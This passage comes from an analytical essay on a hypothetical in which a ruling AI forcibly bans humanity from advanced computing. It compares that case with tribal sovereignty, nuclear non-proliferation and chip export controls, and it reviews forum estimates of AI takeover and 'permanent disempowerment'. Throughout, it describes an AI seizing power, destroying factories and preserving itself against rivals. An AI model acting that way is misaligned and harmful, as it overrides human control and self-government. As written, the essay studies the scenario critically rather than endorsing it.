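But tribes have had ways to contest their treatment that people under the ban would lack. Lone Wolf lost his case, but the judges could have ruled for him. All Native Americans have been citizens since 1924, although some states kept them from voting for decades afterwards. The Menominee won restoration with the help of lawyers, Wisconsin's senators and governor, and nearly every member of the House. Those politicians answered to voters and could be embarrassed by a march. The ruling AI doesn't answer to voters, and no court can overrule it. So the comparison makes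 the AI's treatment of people in the base case look harsher than it is, but it also makes people look more able to challenge that treatment than they would be.

### North Sentinel Island

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, govern themselves more completely than any tribe in the United States. Outsiders estimate that there are 50 to 200 of them. They hunt and fish with bows and spears, and they usually drive visitors away. India claims the island but collects no taxes there and does not try to apply its laws to the islanders. It bars outsiders under a 1956 regulation and patrols an exclusion zone extending several kilometres out to sea.

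India once sought contact with the islanders. Government anthropologists began visiting in 1967 and left gifts on the beach. In 1991, some of the islanders waded out and took coconuts from the anthropologists' hands. The government stopped the visits later that decade, partly because contact had harmed neighbouring peoples, who caught diseases to which they had no immunity. When islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who landed illegally in 2018, nobody put them on trial, and the police gave up trying to recover his body.

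Three months before Chau's death, India's home ministry tried to encourage tourism by removing one of the permits that foreigners needed to visit 29 islands, including North Sentinel. The change had little effect on North Sentinel because other rules still kept visitors away, but nobody asked the islanders about it. The islanders control nearly everything that happens there, but officials in Delhi decide whether that continues.

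Anthropologists and campaigners disagree about what such officials should do. In *Science* in 2015, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued that governments should make carefully planned contact with isolated peoples, most of whom live in the Amazon. They thought such small groups were unlikely to survive indefinitely, and that miners or loggers would eventually reach them without bringing doctors. Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, replied that diseases spread by contact have often killed half a group or more, and that people who want contact can seek it. Brazil has generally avoided making first contact since 1987.

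Both sides are arguing about what is best for the islanders, who take no part in the argument. Nobody can explain the choice to them without first making contact, which they may not want, so officials have to guess their wishes from the arrows shot at outsiders.

People in the base case have much less reason to accept such guesswork. The AI could ask them about the ban without giving anyone measles, and it chooses not to. The restriction also falls on different people. India forbids tourists and fishermen to approach the island and forbids the islanders nothing, mainly because it wants to protect them. The AI forbids people to build something, in order to protect itself. (India has no need of a ban like that, since the islanders couldn't threaten it if they tried.)

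Walker and Hill's argument raises a problem for anyone who thinks a powerful AI would do best to leave people alone. Staying away from North Sentinel means its children die of infections that a nurse could treat. An AI that could cure most diseases but never offered to would let far more people die. Leaving people alone seems easier to defend on the island, where help is dangerous and nobody can ask for it.

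### Zoos, reserves and sovereign animals

The zoo comparison comes up in an online exchange between Soares and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had published rough estimates of how many people would die if misaligned AIs (ones that act against their developers' intentions) took over. He guessed about half on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He thought many might live because sparing them would take so few of an AI's resources that it might do so if it cared about them slightly, or if someone else offered it something in return.

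Soares replied by welcoming what he saw as their shared conclusion that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best reduce humanity to "something like zoo animals". He was less hopeful than Greenblatt about even that outcome. He expected any weak preferences an AI had about humans to become distorted, so that it would probably most want to keep something other than existing people. Zoos do something similar when they decide which animals to breed.

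Soares meant the zoo as the best that people could hope for, and he did not argue in his reply that survivors would be confined. Greenblatt's estimates still show why confinement is natural to imagine. Storing people's minds on computers might be the way to keep them in existence that takes the fewest resources. Keeping them physically alive, perhaps in shelters while the AI's industry boiled the oceans, would take more. Leaving Earth habitable would take more again, although Greenblatt still put it below a billionth of the AI's resources. An AI that cared just enough to keep people alive might stop at the shelters, where life would be much like that in a zoo. The base case assumes an AI willing to give up slightly more.

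In a zoo, keepers choose an animal's home, food and mates. The AI in the base case chooses none of these, so its subjects are not in a zoo in the ordinary sense. Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario differs because people there feel caged. In a wildlife reserve, animals find their own food and raise their young as they like. Rangers guard the boundary and step in occasionally, for example to remove a bear that has learned to raid campsites.

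The base case looks much more like a reserve than a zoo, because the AI would step in only to enforce the ban. But the bears in a reserve have no say if the rangers change its rules, or close it because the land has become valuable. If Soares meant only that people would live at the AI's discretion, his point applies to a reserve as well as a zoo. The zoo comparison is misleading if it suggests that the AI would have to run people's lives.

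In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka describe a third possibility. They propose treating domesticated animals as fellow citizens and wild animals as members of sovereign communities. They think a community can be sovereign without political institutions if it can look after itself and has an interest in not being ruled by outsiders. Humans would have to stop taking a wild community's territory and compensate it for harm from their roads and pollution. They could still help in a disaster, as long as their help did not undermine the community's independence.

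A wolf's day might be the same in a well-run reserve and in a sovereign territory. But in a reserve, humans have authority over the land and choose to leave the wolves alone, while in a sovereign territory they have no right to govern the wolves. By this standard, the AI treats people as reserve animals. To treat them as a sovereign community, it would have to accept that its strength gave it no right to rule them. It would then need to justify the ban to them and perhaps compensate them for what they lost, for instance by sharing cures.

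The philosopher Oscar Horta objected in 2013 that *Zoopolis* is too optimistic about nature. Most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully, so he thinks their communities resemble failed states more than successful ones, and that humans should intervene to help. An AI could make a similar argument about human societies, which have wars and famines. But people can say which kinds of help they want and which they would resent, and an AI that took their sovereignty seriously would have to take those views into account.

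People could not enforce this sovereignty against the AI, just as wolves cannot enforce it against humans. Recognition would still matter because it would give people grounds to complain if the AI broke the terms. The Menominee had such grounds in their treaties, but they also had a Congress that eventually listened.

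## Are people under the ban like states without nuclear weapons?

Japan has no nuclear weapons and has promised not to build any. Nine countries have them, and several of those could destroy Japan within hours. Yet hardly anyone would say the Japanese have lost control of their country. They elect their own governments, run one of the world's largest economies and bargain hard with nuclear-armed countries. More than 180 other countries also have no nuclear weapons.

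The comparison with states that lack nuclear weapons is probably the best one for someone who thinks that people in the base case are not disempowered. In both situations, a stronger party keeps a very dangerous technology to itself, while everyone else goes without it and otherwise runs their own affairs. If Japan can be sovereign without nuclear weapons, perhaps humanity can be sovereign without advanced computing. Whether that follows depends on what makes Japan's position tolerable, and on whether the same would be true for people under the ban.

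### The bargain in the treaty

Most countries agreed not to have nuclear weapons by joining the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968 and has about 190 members. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

Under Article I, these five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, all the other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires the other members, but not the five, to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not being turned into bombs.

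The countries without weapons get two things in return. Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to sharing equipment and knowledge. In Article VI, every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

A member can also leave the treaty. Article X requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put the country's supreme interests at risk, but each country judges for itself whether such events have occurred. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and claimed to have served nearly all of its notice during an earlier attempt. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that the IAEA's governors reported North Korea to the UN Security Council a month later, but that the treaty's members issued no statement on the withdrawal.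 North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons.

The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995, they made it permanent. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explains that Arab states agreed only because the conference also adopted a resolution, aimed at Israel, calling on every country in the Middle East to join. The Arab states could bargain because the five nuclear-weapon states wanted something from them, whereas the AI in the base case wants nothing that people could withhold.

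### "Nuclear apartheid"

India never joined the treaty. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and carried out five more tests in May 1998. A few months later, Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognized nuclear states safer. He wrote that India would have preferred everyone to disarm, but the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made the unequal arrangement permanent.

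Singh also pointed out that many countries without nuclear weapons rely on another country's for protection. The United States protects Japan, South Korea, Australia and its European allies, while Africa and southern Asia have no such protection. Japan's comfortable position therefore depends partly on having a powerful ally, which people under the ban would not have.

Perkovich (1998), in *Think Again*, thought domestic politics and national pride had motivated India more than security. He quoted a spokesman for the party that later ordered the tests, who had hoped that with the bomb "an Indian will talk straight and walk straight". But Perkovich took the resentment seriously. He argued that few things in politics move people as much as unfairness, and that countries would not support the treaty forever if it permanently divided them into haves and have-nots.

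Christopher Ford, an American arms control official and lawyer, argued in *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011) that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation, so whether countries have equal access to them hardly matters by comparison. In his view, an unfair arrangement is perfectly good if it prevents a nuclear war, and letting more countries have the bomb would make the world fairer only by making it more dangerous.

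Defenders of the ruling AI could use this argument, since a rival AI might kill everyone. But Ford's reasoning supports whatever arrangement makes catastrophe least likely, and the ruling AI could also kill everyone. Ford accepts that there may be a moral case against anybody having nuclear weapons. People in the base case could raise the same moral objection to the AI's power, and the danger from rivals wouldn't refute it.

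The political scientist Joseph Nye took a middle position in a column for the Taipei Times (2005). He thought countries could reasonably accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons if those with weapons kept them only for self-defence, took special steps to make their use less likely, helped preserve the independence of all states, and reduced their arsenals when politics allowed. Nye believed that the treaty came close to meeting these conditions. The AI arguably meets the first, because it bans chips to protect itself. It fails the others, because it does nothing to reassure people, would let one country conquer another, and has no plan to give up any of its power.

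Tannenwald thinks international rules can treat countries differently if there is a principled reason. In the NPT, the reason is that the five recognized nuclear states will eventually disarm too, so the inequality has to end at some point, even if that is far off. She thinks many countries now see the treaty as a way of managing the existing order for the benefit of the five. For instance, the IAEA checks that other countries don't build nuclear weapons, but no agency monitors disarmament, and the five have rejected proposals to create one.

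The record since then supports her worry. Members review the treaty at a conference about every five years. The latest ended on 22 May 2026 after four weeks of talks, and was the third in a row to produce no agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran, while Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for resisting serious talks about disarmament.

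There has been some progress on the promise to disarm. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. But a country that joined in 1970 expecting the five to give up their weapons is still waiting more than half a century later. People under the ban would be in a weaker position, because they would have no such promise to appeal to.

### Bans imposed by force

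Some countries that go without a weapon have not signed a treaty giving it up. Some have gone without it since losing a war, which makes them more like people in the base case.

In April 1946, the four powers occupying Germany issued Control Council Law No. 25 on scientific research. It banned military research and applied work in fields such as nuclear physics, rocketry and aircraft design, and required researchers in some other fields to ask for permission. The victors kept these technologies for themselves, and the United States had already begun moving German rocket engineers to Texas.

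Germans were disempowered in 1946, but mainly because foreign generals governed them. West Germany elected its own parliament in 1949, while limits on its nuclear research lasted until the occupation ended in 1955. In the years between, West Germans wrote their own laws and rebuilt their industry, so it would be odd to call them powerless because they couldn't run a reactor.

By the time the limits ended, West Germany had promised its new allies not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. In 1957, eighteen of its leading nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, said they would not help build any. Many Germans had come to support a policy that the victors first imposed. People under the ban might also come to support it, especially if they feared a rival AI. But the Allies eased the limits because they wanted West Germany's help against the Soviet Union. The AI needs nobody's help,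 so it would not have that reason to ease the ban.

Iraq's restrictions followed its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, any missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and all work towards a nuclear bomb. Iraq accepted, though it had little choice. International inspectors destroyed a lot of equipment, and the Council kept up economic sanctions that impoverished the country.

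The resolution did promise Iraq that the ban on buying its exports would end once the Council agreed that it had complied. But Iraq obstructed the inspectors, who left in 1998 and came back only in late 2002. They then found no banned stockpiles and asked for more time. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway, and its own investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and never restarted its nuclear programme. The inspectors could judge Iraq's compliance fairly independently, but they could not restrain the United States, the strongest party.

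Iran joined the NPT in 1970, and in 2015 it agreed to further limits in exchange for relief from sanctions. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and *enrichment* raises that share. Power stations typically need a few percent and bombs about 90%. The 2015 agreement capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%. Inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the terms, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

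Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. By then, Iran had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

The IAEA doesn't know what has happened to the uranium, which could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Its governors referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. On 15 November, an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The head of the IAEA had said in October he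 had seen no attempt to rebuild the sites.

Iranian lawmakers also introduced a bill in March to leave the NPT, and one wrote on X that membership had neither benefited Iran nor protected it from attack, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were still debating the idea in mid-November.

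Bombing a centrifuge hall is much like what the AI does to a half-built chip factory. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* quotes the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, describing a similar goal. He defined victory as Iran never having a nuclear weapon, "one way or the other". But Iran can still shut out inspectors, keep its enemies uncertain about its uranium and threaten to leave the treaty. Its enemies also went far beyond a ban on one technology when they killed its leader. Iran has therefore suffered much more violence than people in the base case, but it has more ways to resist.

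### What are assurances worth?

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had well over a thousand nuclear warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States assured it that they would respect its independence and borders and not use force against it.

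Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. If Ukraine faced nuclear threats or attack, the signatories had to seek action from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Nye (2022) warns against concluding that Ukraine would have been safe if it had kept the warheads. He thinks all countries gain more in the long run from a strong system for limiting nuclear weapons than from having their own arsenals.

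Nye may be right about the warheads, but the assurances did not stop Russia from attacking Ukraine. An assurance from the AI would be weaker still. When Russia attacked, other countries sent Ukraine weapons and money and imposed sanctions on Russia, partly because they feared for themselves. If the AI promised never to do more than ban advanced computing and then broke that promise, nobody would be strong enough to help.

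Ukraine is also evidence for the other side, because it has fought a nuclear power for years without nuclear weapons and has kept its government and most of its territory. Nuclear weapons are hard to use for conquest, since a country that used them would risk retaliation, isolation and the ruin of what it wanted to capture. A non-nuclear country can therefore have a good deal of power against a nuclear one. The AI's advantage probably has no such limit, because it could presumably take control of a country without destroying it.

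### Advanced chips and China

The export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 are the closest thing to a real ban on advanced computing. They restrict sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the machines for making them. They don't forbid China from building its own, but they make that harder.

The controls have expanded, much as a ban in the base case might. The original rules covered chips that were very fast and also exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia, the leading designer, soon offered China versions that exchanged data more slowly and so were not covered. A year later, the American government rewrote the limits to cover those too.

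Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule meant to stop this, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a certain amount of computing to companies based in China and some other countries. The limit is equal to the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 H100s at one site in 2024.

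Data centres and exporters must also find out who ultimately owns their customers, so a rule meant to keep chips from China now requires them to investigate who is using computers in Malaysia or Brazil. The rule exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. An AI could likewise exempt harmless uses, but it would have to track who was using the machines and for what.

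American policy has loosened in other ways. In January 2026, the government began reviewing licence applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that President Trump had told President Xi in December that he would allow such sales. Officials will also review applications under the November rule case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

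Chinese officials say the controls are unjust, and China complained to the World Trade Organization about them in December 2022. But hardly anyone calls China disempowered. It has the world's second-largest economy and hundreds of nuclear warheads, and its companies design AI chips and train capable AI models. It can also retaliate. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which American manufacturers badly need, and the United States responded by suspending one of its export rules as part of a truce.

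All of this shows that a country can remain powerful while short of the best chips for a few years, but not that it could go without them forever. In September 2022, the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. If the controls worked perfectly, China never caught up, and AI became the main source of economic and military strength, China might depend on American restraint about as much as people in the base case depend on the AI's. One reason people don't call China disempowered is that they don't expect this to happen.

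### Sovereign but subordinate

Formal sovereignty is a legal status. A country that has it can sign treaties, send ambassadors and take a seat at the United Nations, and no other government has legal authority over it. But it may still have to do much of what a stronger country wants.

In *Regional hierarchy*, the political scientist David Lake (2009) argues that states commonly form hierarchies, in which a dominant state provides order and the citizens of a subordinate state accept its authority in return. These arrangements range from colonies to modern alliances. In a review of Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations*, G. John Ikenberry writes that they differ in how much sovereignty the weaker state signs over. Japan, which hosts American bases and relies on American protection, is fully sovereign in law but partly subordinate in Lake's sense.

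Such a bargain can benefit the weaker side. In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake found that subordinate states spend a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence than states outside such relationships. They seem to trade some sovereignty for protection.

There is no such trade in the base case. The AI doesn't stop wars, so people would still need armies to protect them from each other. It arguably provides order by preventing rival AIs, which might be a valuable service. But in Lake's account, a dominant state has to provide enough for its subordinates to accept its authority. The AI relies on force alone, so it would lose nothing if everyone on Earth rejected its authority.

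In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit extends his theory of freedom to countries. He proposes that peoples whose governments represent them should be free from domination by one another and by international bodies. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he tests for this by asking whether a people's representatives can talk straight to those of other peoples, without fear or deference. The Indian party spokesman who expected to "talk straight" once India had the bomb hoped for something similar.

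Some countries pass this test without nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, New Zealand refused to let American warships into its ports unless it was satisfied that they carried no nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand but did nothing worse, and New Zealand kept the policy. A human government under the ban could denounce the AI every day, since the AI censors nobody, but it could not refuse the AI anything the AI really wanted.

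Pettit's critics would extend his conclusion to people ruled by a human dictator under the ban. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes his view that only representative states have a valid claim against domination. It argues that dominating any state means dominating its people, because doing so limits their basic power to decide how to constitute themselves. People under a dictator would therefore have a complaint against both the AI and the dictator. Laborde and Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State?*, add that bodies other than states can dominate states, so it would not matter that the AI is not a government.

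### Six tests

The cases differ from the base case in six ways that affect how much power the weaker side keeps.

| Case | Did the weaker side consent? | Can it get out? | What does the stronger side owe? | What is banned? | Is there an independent judge? | Does the gap in power grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear NPT members | Yes | Yes, with three months' notice | Disarmament talks and help with nuclear energy | Nuclear weapons | Partly | Not much |
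| Germany, 1946–1955 | No | Not until the Allies agreed | Nothing under the research law | Military research and some civilian fields | No | No, it shrank |
| Iraq after 1991 | Only after defeat | Not until the Security Council agreed | An end to sanctions after compliance | Weapons of mass destruction and longer-range missiles | Yes, but without power over the United States | Yes, under sanctions |
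| Iran | Yes to the NPT and the 2015 deal, no to the strikes | Legally yes, but at great risk | Sanctions relief, until 2018 | Nuclear weapons, and in practice much enrichment | Yes, but without power to stop the strikes | Unclear |
| Ukraine after 1994 | Yes, under pressure | Yes, as an NPT member | Respect for its borders, which Russia broke | Nuclear weapons | None that could restrain Russia | Not decisively |
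| China since 2022 | No | Yes, by making its own chips | Nothing fixed | Imports of the fastest chips and of tools to make them | None that the United States accepts | Disputed |
| Base case | No | No | Nothing | Advanced computing, including for peaceful use | No | Almost certainly |

A state's consent to restrictions matters less than one might expect. Germany and China never agreed to the restrictions on them, and both did well. Some NPT members joined under heavy pressure, and signing would help them little if they had no other source of strength.

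The ability to leave is more important, even for countries that never use it. Japan extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel and could probably build a bomb fairly quickly. The United States knows this, which gives it an extra reason to keep its promise to protect Japan. A right to leave therefore gives a country some influence while it stays. India gained even more by never joining. According to Tannenwald, the United States agreed in 2005 to sell it civilian nuclear technology, contrary to a thirty-year-old rule, and other suppliers made an exception for it in 2008. People under the ban cannot refuse or leave, and the AI watches for factories that would give them the option.

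Nuclear weapons also have hardly any use apart from deterring or destroying an enemy, so a country without them can still have every medicine, machine and industry it can afford. Advanced computing has many peaceful uses, far more than uranium enrichment has, and even limits on enrichment have caused disputes. In 2013, South Korea wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for its power industry, but American officials refused to agree. Tannenwald reports that South Koreans thought this deeply unfair because Japan was allowed to do both.

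The process for judging violations of the NPT is only partly independent. The IAEA's inspectors work for an international body, but its governors send serious cases to the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states all have vetoes. This makes the Council a poor place to bring a complaint against one of the five. Still, a country accused of cheating can present its evidence there, and the five sometimes disagree with each other. In the base case, by contrast, the AI decides whether a building is a forbidden chip factory, and nobody can make it review that decision.

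The comparison is weakest on the last test, because the advantage from nuclear weapons has a limit. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads. West Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons, yet their economies grew faster than those of Britain and France for decades after the war. The advantage from advanced computing may have no such limit, because an AI can use it to design better chips, AI systems and factories.

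Japan's position has been roughly stable for eighty years, and Japan could change course if its position got worse. People under the ban would start with no way to resist the AI, and they would fall further behind every year. If the AI's resources grew by 10% a year and humanity's by 2%, which are invented rates, the ratio of the AI's resources to humanity's would grow about 1,900-fold in a century.

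## Does the ban take away humanity's long-term future?

Living people could notice most of the losses described so far, such as a cure that comes too late or a chip factory that never opens. Researchers who study *existential risk* are more concerned with what humanity could become over millions or billions of years. By some of their definitions, even a peaceful, democratic world is a catastrophe if its people can never get past a certain level of technology.

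### Bostrom's four kinds of catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines an existential risk as a danger that intelligent life from Earth will die out early, or will permanently lose most of its potential for desirable development. He divides the possible catastrophes into four classes, according to whether and how humanity reaches *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. Nobody knows exactly what a mature civilisation could do, but it could presumably cure almost any disease, travel to other galaxies and build AI about as capable as physics allows.

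| Class | What happens | Does the base case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | No, though extinction might follow later |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Yes, if the ban never ends |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can put right | Only if the AI's civilisation counts as humanity's |
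| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them | No |

The base case looks like permanent stagnation. Technological maturity means the greatest possible control over nature, which must include the best possible AI, so people who can never build advanced AI can never reach it. The closest match among the forms of stagnation Bostrom describes is *plateauing*, in which progress levels off far below the maximum.

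Each generation on a plateau might believe it was living in an age of progress. People could go on breeding better crops, designing better vaccines and proving new theorems for thousands of years. Bostrom's classes depend on where progress finally stops, and people could take a very long time to get there.

They also depend on the ban being permanent. If the AI lifted it after a thousand years, humanity would have suffered a long delay but could still reach maturity, unless the AI had by then taken everything people needed to get there.

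### Whose potential counts?

Bostrom's definition is about intelligent life from Earth, while his four classes are about humanity. The difference hardly matters if people are the only intelligent life from Earth, but in the base case the ruling AI is intelligent too, and people presumably built it here. Bales quotes a similar definition from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that also covers any intelligent life from Earth. If the AI reaches technological maturity and builds something wonderful across the galaxy, there has been no existential catastrophe by this definition, even if people took no part.

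The philosopher Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) seems to give the opposite answer to Bostrom's, unless the ruling AI counts as part of humanity. Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, summarises Ord's definition as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including its wellbeing, flourishing and achievements. If people can never leave their plateau, an AI's achievements elsewhere would not seem to make up for that. But Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people bring into existence. The answer then depends on whether the ruling AI is a moral agent, meaning roughly something that can act rightly or wrongly, and intelligence alone may not make it one.

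Whether the ban is an existential catastrophe also depends on what the AI does with its power. If it fills the galaxy with worthwhile lives, humans have lost their influence without an existential catastrophe, at least on the broader definitions. If it fills the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, the result matches one of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation, a rich and technologically advanced future with nobody to enjoy it. If the AI stays near Earth and does little except enforce the ban, neither humans nor the AI achieve much of what they could have, which is stagnation on either definition.

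Some people who work on these risks already think about the future in the broader way. In *Discussion thread existential choices debate week*, an online debate about whether to focus on preventing extinction, one contributor wrote that reducing the risk from AI is almost entirely about improving the futures in which "we" (the contributor's quotation marks) survive, "even if all the humans die". Someone with this outlook could consider the base case a good future, depending on the AI.

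Bales describes a case in which AI systems take the galaxy and leave people the Earth, which falls between the two definitions. His considerations about whether to call that disenfranchisement "disempowerment" do not settle the question for the base case. A large share might be fair for AI systems that had moral status and outnumbered humans, but the ruling AI may be a single system, and greater numbers would not justify a ban it never discussed with anyone. The base case also leaves open whether the AI would build a civilisation worth having. Whether morality demands vast resources depends on how value grows with them.

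Even if the AI's civilisation were better than anything people would have built, people might still have good reason to mind. In *A Good Exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield argues that reasons to prolong the human species are *partial*, meaning that they come from people's particular relationships to the generations whose existence is at stake. Such reasons can conflict with what is impartially best. Similarly, the farmer could accept that the AI makes better use of the galaxy than her descendants would, and still want some of it for them.

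### Is permanent disempowerment the likely outcome?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that if current AI development soon leads to AI that can advance technology without human help, humanity will probably survive and live well, but on a tiny fraction of the resources it could have had. He calls this *permanent disempowerment*. AI systems would only have to keep nearly all the reachable matter for themselves, so it requires neither a war nor a ban on anything.

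He starts from how people treat animals. The species people drive to extinction tend to be costly to preserve, and people treat farm animals badly because doing so produces cheap food. A superintelligent AI would have no use for human labour or bodies, so it would gain nothing by treating people badly. It could also keep people alive with few resources, because it would already have excellent technology and could provide it using only a fraction of the matter and computing power set aside for them. Even a slight concern for human welfare might then be enough to keep people alive and comfortable.

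Nesov thinks AI systems could acquire such a concern because developers train them on human writing. He compares it to how people would feel if they discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them was completely safe and required giving up almost nothing. But few would hand over half the planet, and Nesov doesn't expect AI systems to hand over many galaxies. His rough estimates are a 20% chance of extinction, perhaps a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant share of the universe, and perhaps a 1% chance of something that badly distorts human life. That leaves 77% for permanent disempowerment.

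Part of Nesov's argument closely resembles the base case. He suggests that the first AI systems as capable as people might be afraid to build superintelligence, because they wouldn't know how to make it safe for themselves. To protect themselves, they might enforce a long pause on developing anything more capable, which would be a ban on rival AIs. He expects the pause to end once they have solved the problem, perhaps after decades, while the ban in the base case has no end in sight. One commenter thinks such a pause is unlikely, since an AI might have no particular attachment to its current values and would want to press ahead.

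Other commenters question whether an AI that cared so little about people would keep them alive. One calls the equilibrium "very fragile", since an AI that cared a little less would let people die out, and one that cared a little more would share power with them. A commenter in another online discussion makes a similar point and expects either extinction or something close to utopia.

Nesov's critics also use an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky about a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of solar collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light. An AI that left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would give up the same fraction of its wealth as a billionaire who gave away a few dollars, yet billionaires don't send a few dollars to everyone who would like them. Nesov replies that humanity as a whole is a much more noticeable cause than any single person. Another commenter adds that people put some effort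 into preserving endangered species and historical objects. The critic who raised the analogy doubts that humanity would look so important to a superintelligence. He also points out that Jeff Bezos paid to raise the Apollo 11 engines from the seabed, but that this gave the engines no control over what happened to them.

When asked what would happen if the AI wanted to use up the whole biosphere quickly, Nesov concedes that it might store everyone digitally, or let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Either would preserve what he calls the future of humanity, which he defines broadly enough to include minds that were never human. But recreating humanity would do little for the people who had died, so his 77% includes some outcomes that most people would call a massacre.

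Another reader asked why an intelligent being should always want more, when so many human traditions praise moderation. Someone answered that less greedy AI systems would lose out to greedier ones. Competition among people doesn't always favor the greedier. The heads of the largest companies are generally less ruthless than warlords, though this may be because of laws and courts. Bales also guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. If he is right, the ruling AI might settle for a few stars and leave the rest of the universe alone.

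The conditional part of Nesov's argument is fairly convincing. If an AI cared slightly about people, it would need few resources to keep them alive but would have to give up far more to give them a large share. The percentages are personal guesses, and they depend heavily on whether AI systems will care about people at all, which is the step with the least evidence.

### A limit on resources and a limit on technology

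Nesov describes permanent disempowerment as a limit on resources, whereas the base case limits technology. The two are easy to confuse because both leave people alive under a far stronger AI.

| | Humanity can claim a large share of the universe | Humanity has only a tiny share |
|---|---|---|
| Any technology allowed | Its full potential remains open | Nesov's permanent disempowerment |
| Advanced computing banned | The base case, if the AI stays near Earth and lets people leave | The base case, if the AI takes everything else |

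People in Nesov's future could be far better off in daily life than people in the base case. They could have cures for ageing, superintelligent advisers and perhaps minds that run on computers. They would run short of resources only if they wanted to grow very numerous or very large, or to last until the stars had burned out and energy became scarce. People in the base case might be free to settle a galaxy but still die of cancers that an AI could have cured.

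A limit on resources and a limit on computing each tend to produce some of the other. In Nesov's future, nobody could become as intelligent as the strongest AI systems, because the matter people have can do only so much computing. In the base case, people would be slow to build starships, and a fast-moving AI could take most stars before they arrived. The AI might also forbid people to leave Earth in order to enforce the ban on advanced computing, because it could easily watch one planet for chip factories but would have much more trouble watching a thousand settlements light years apart.

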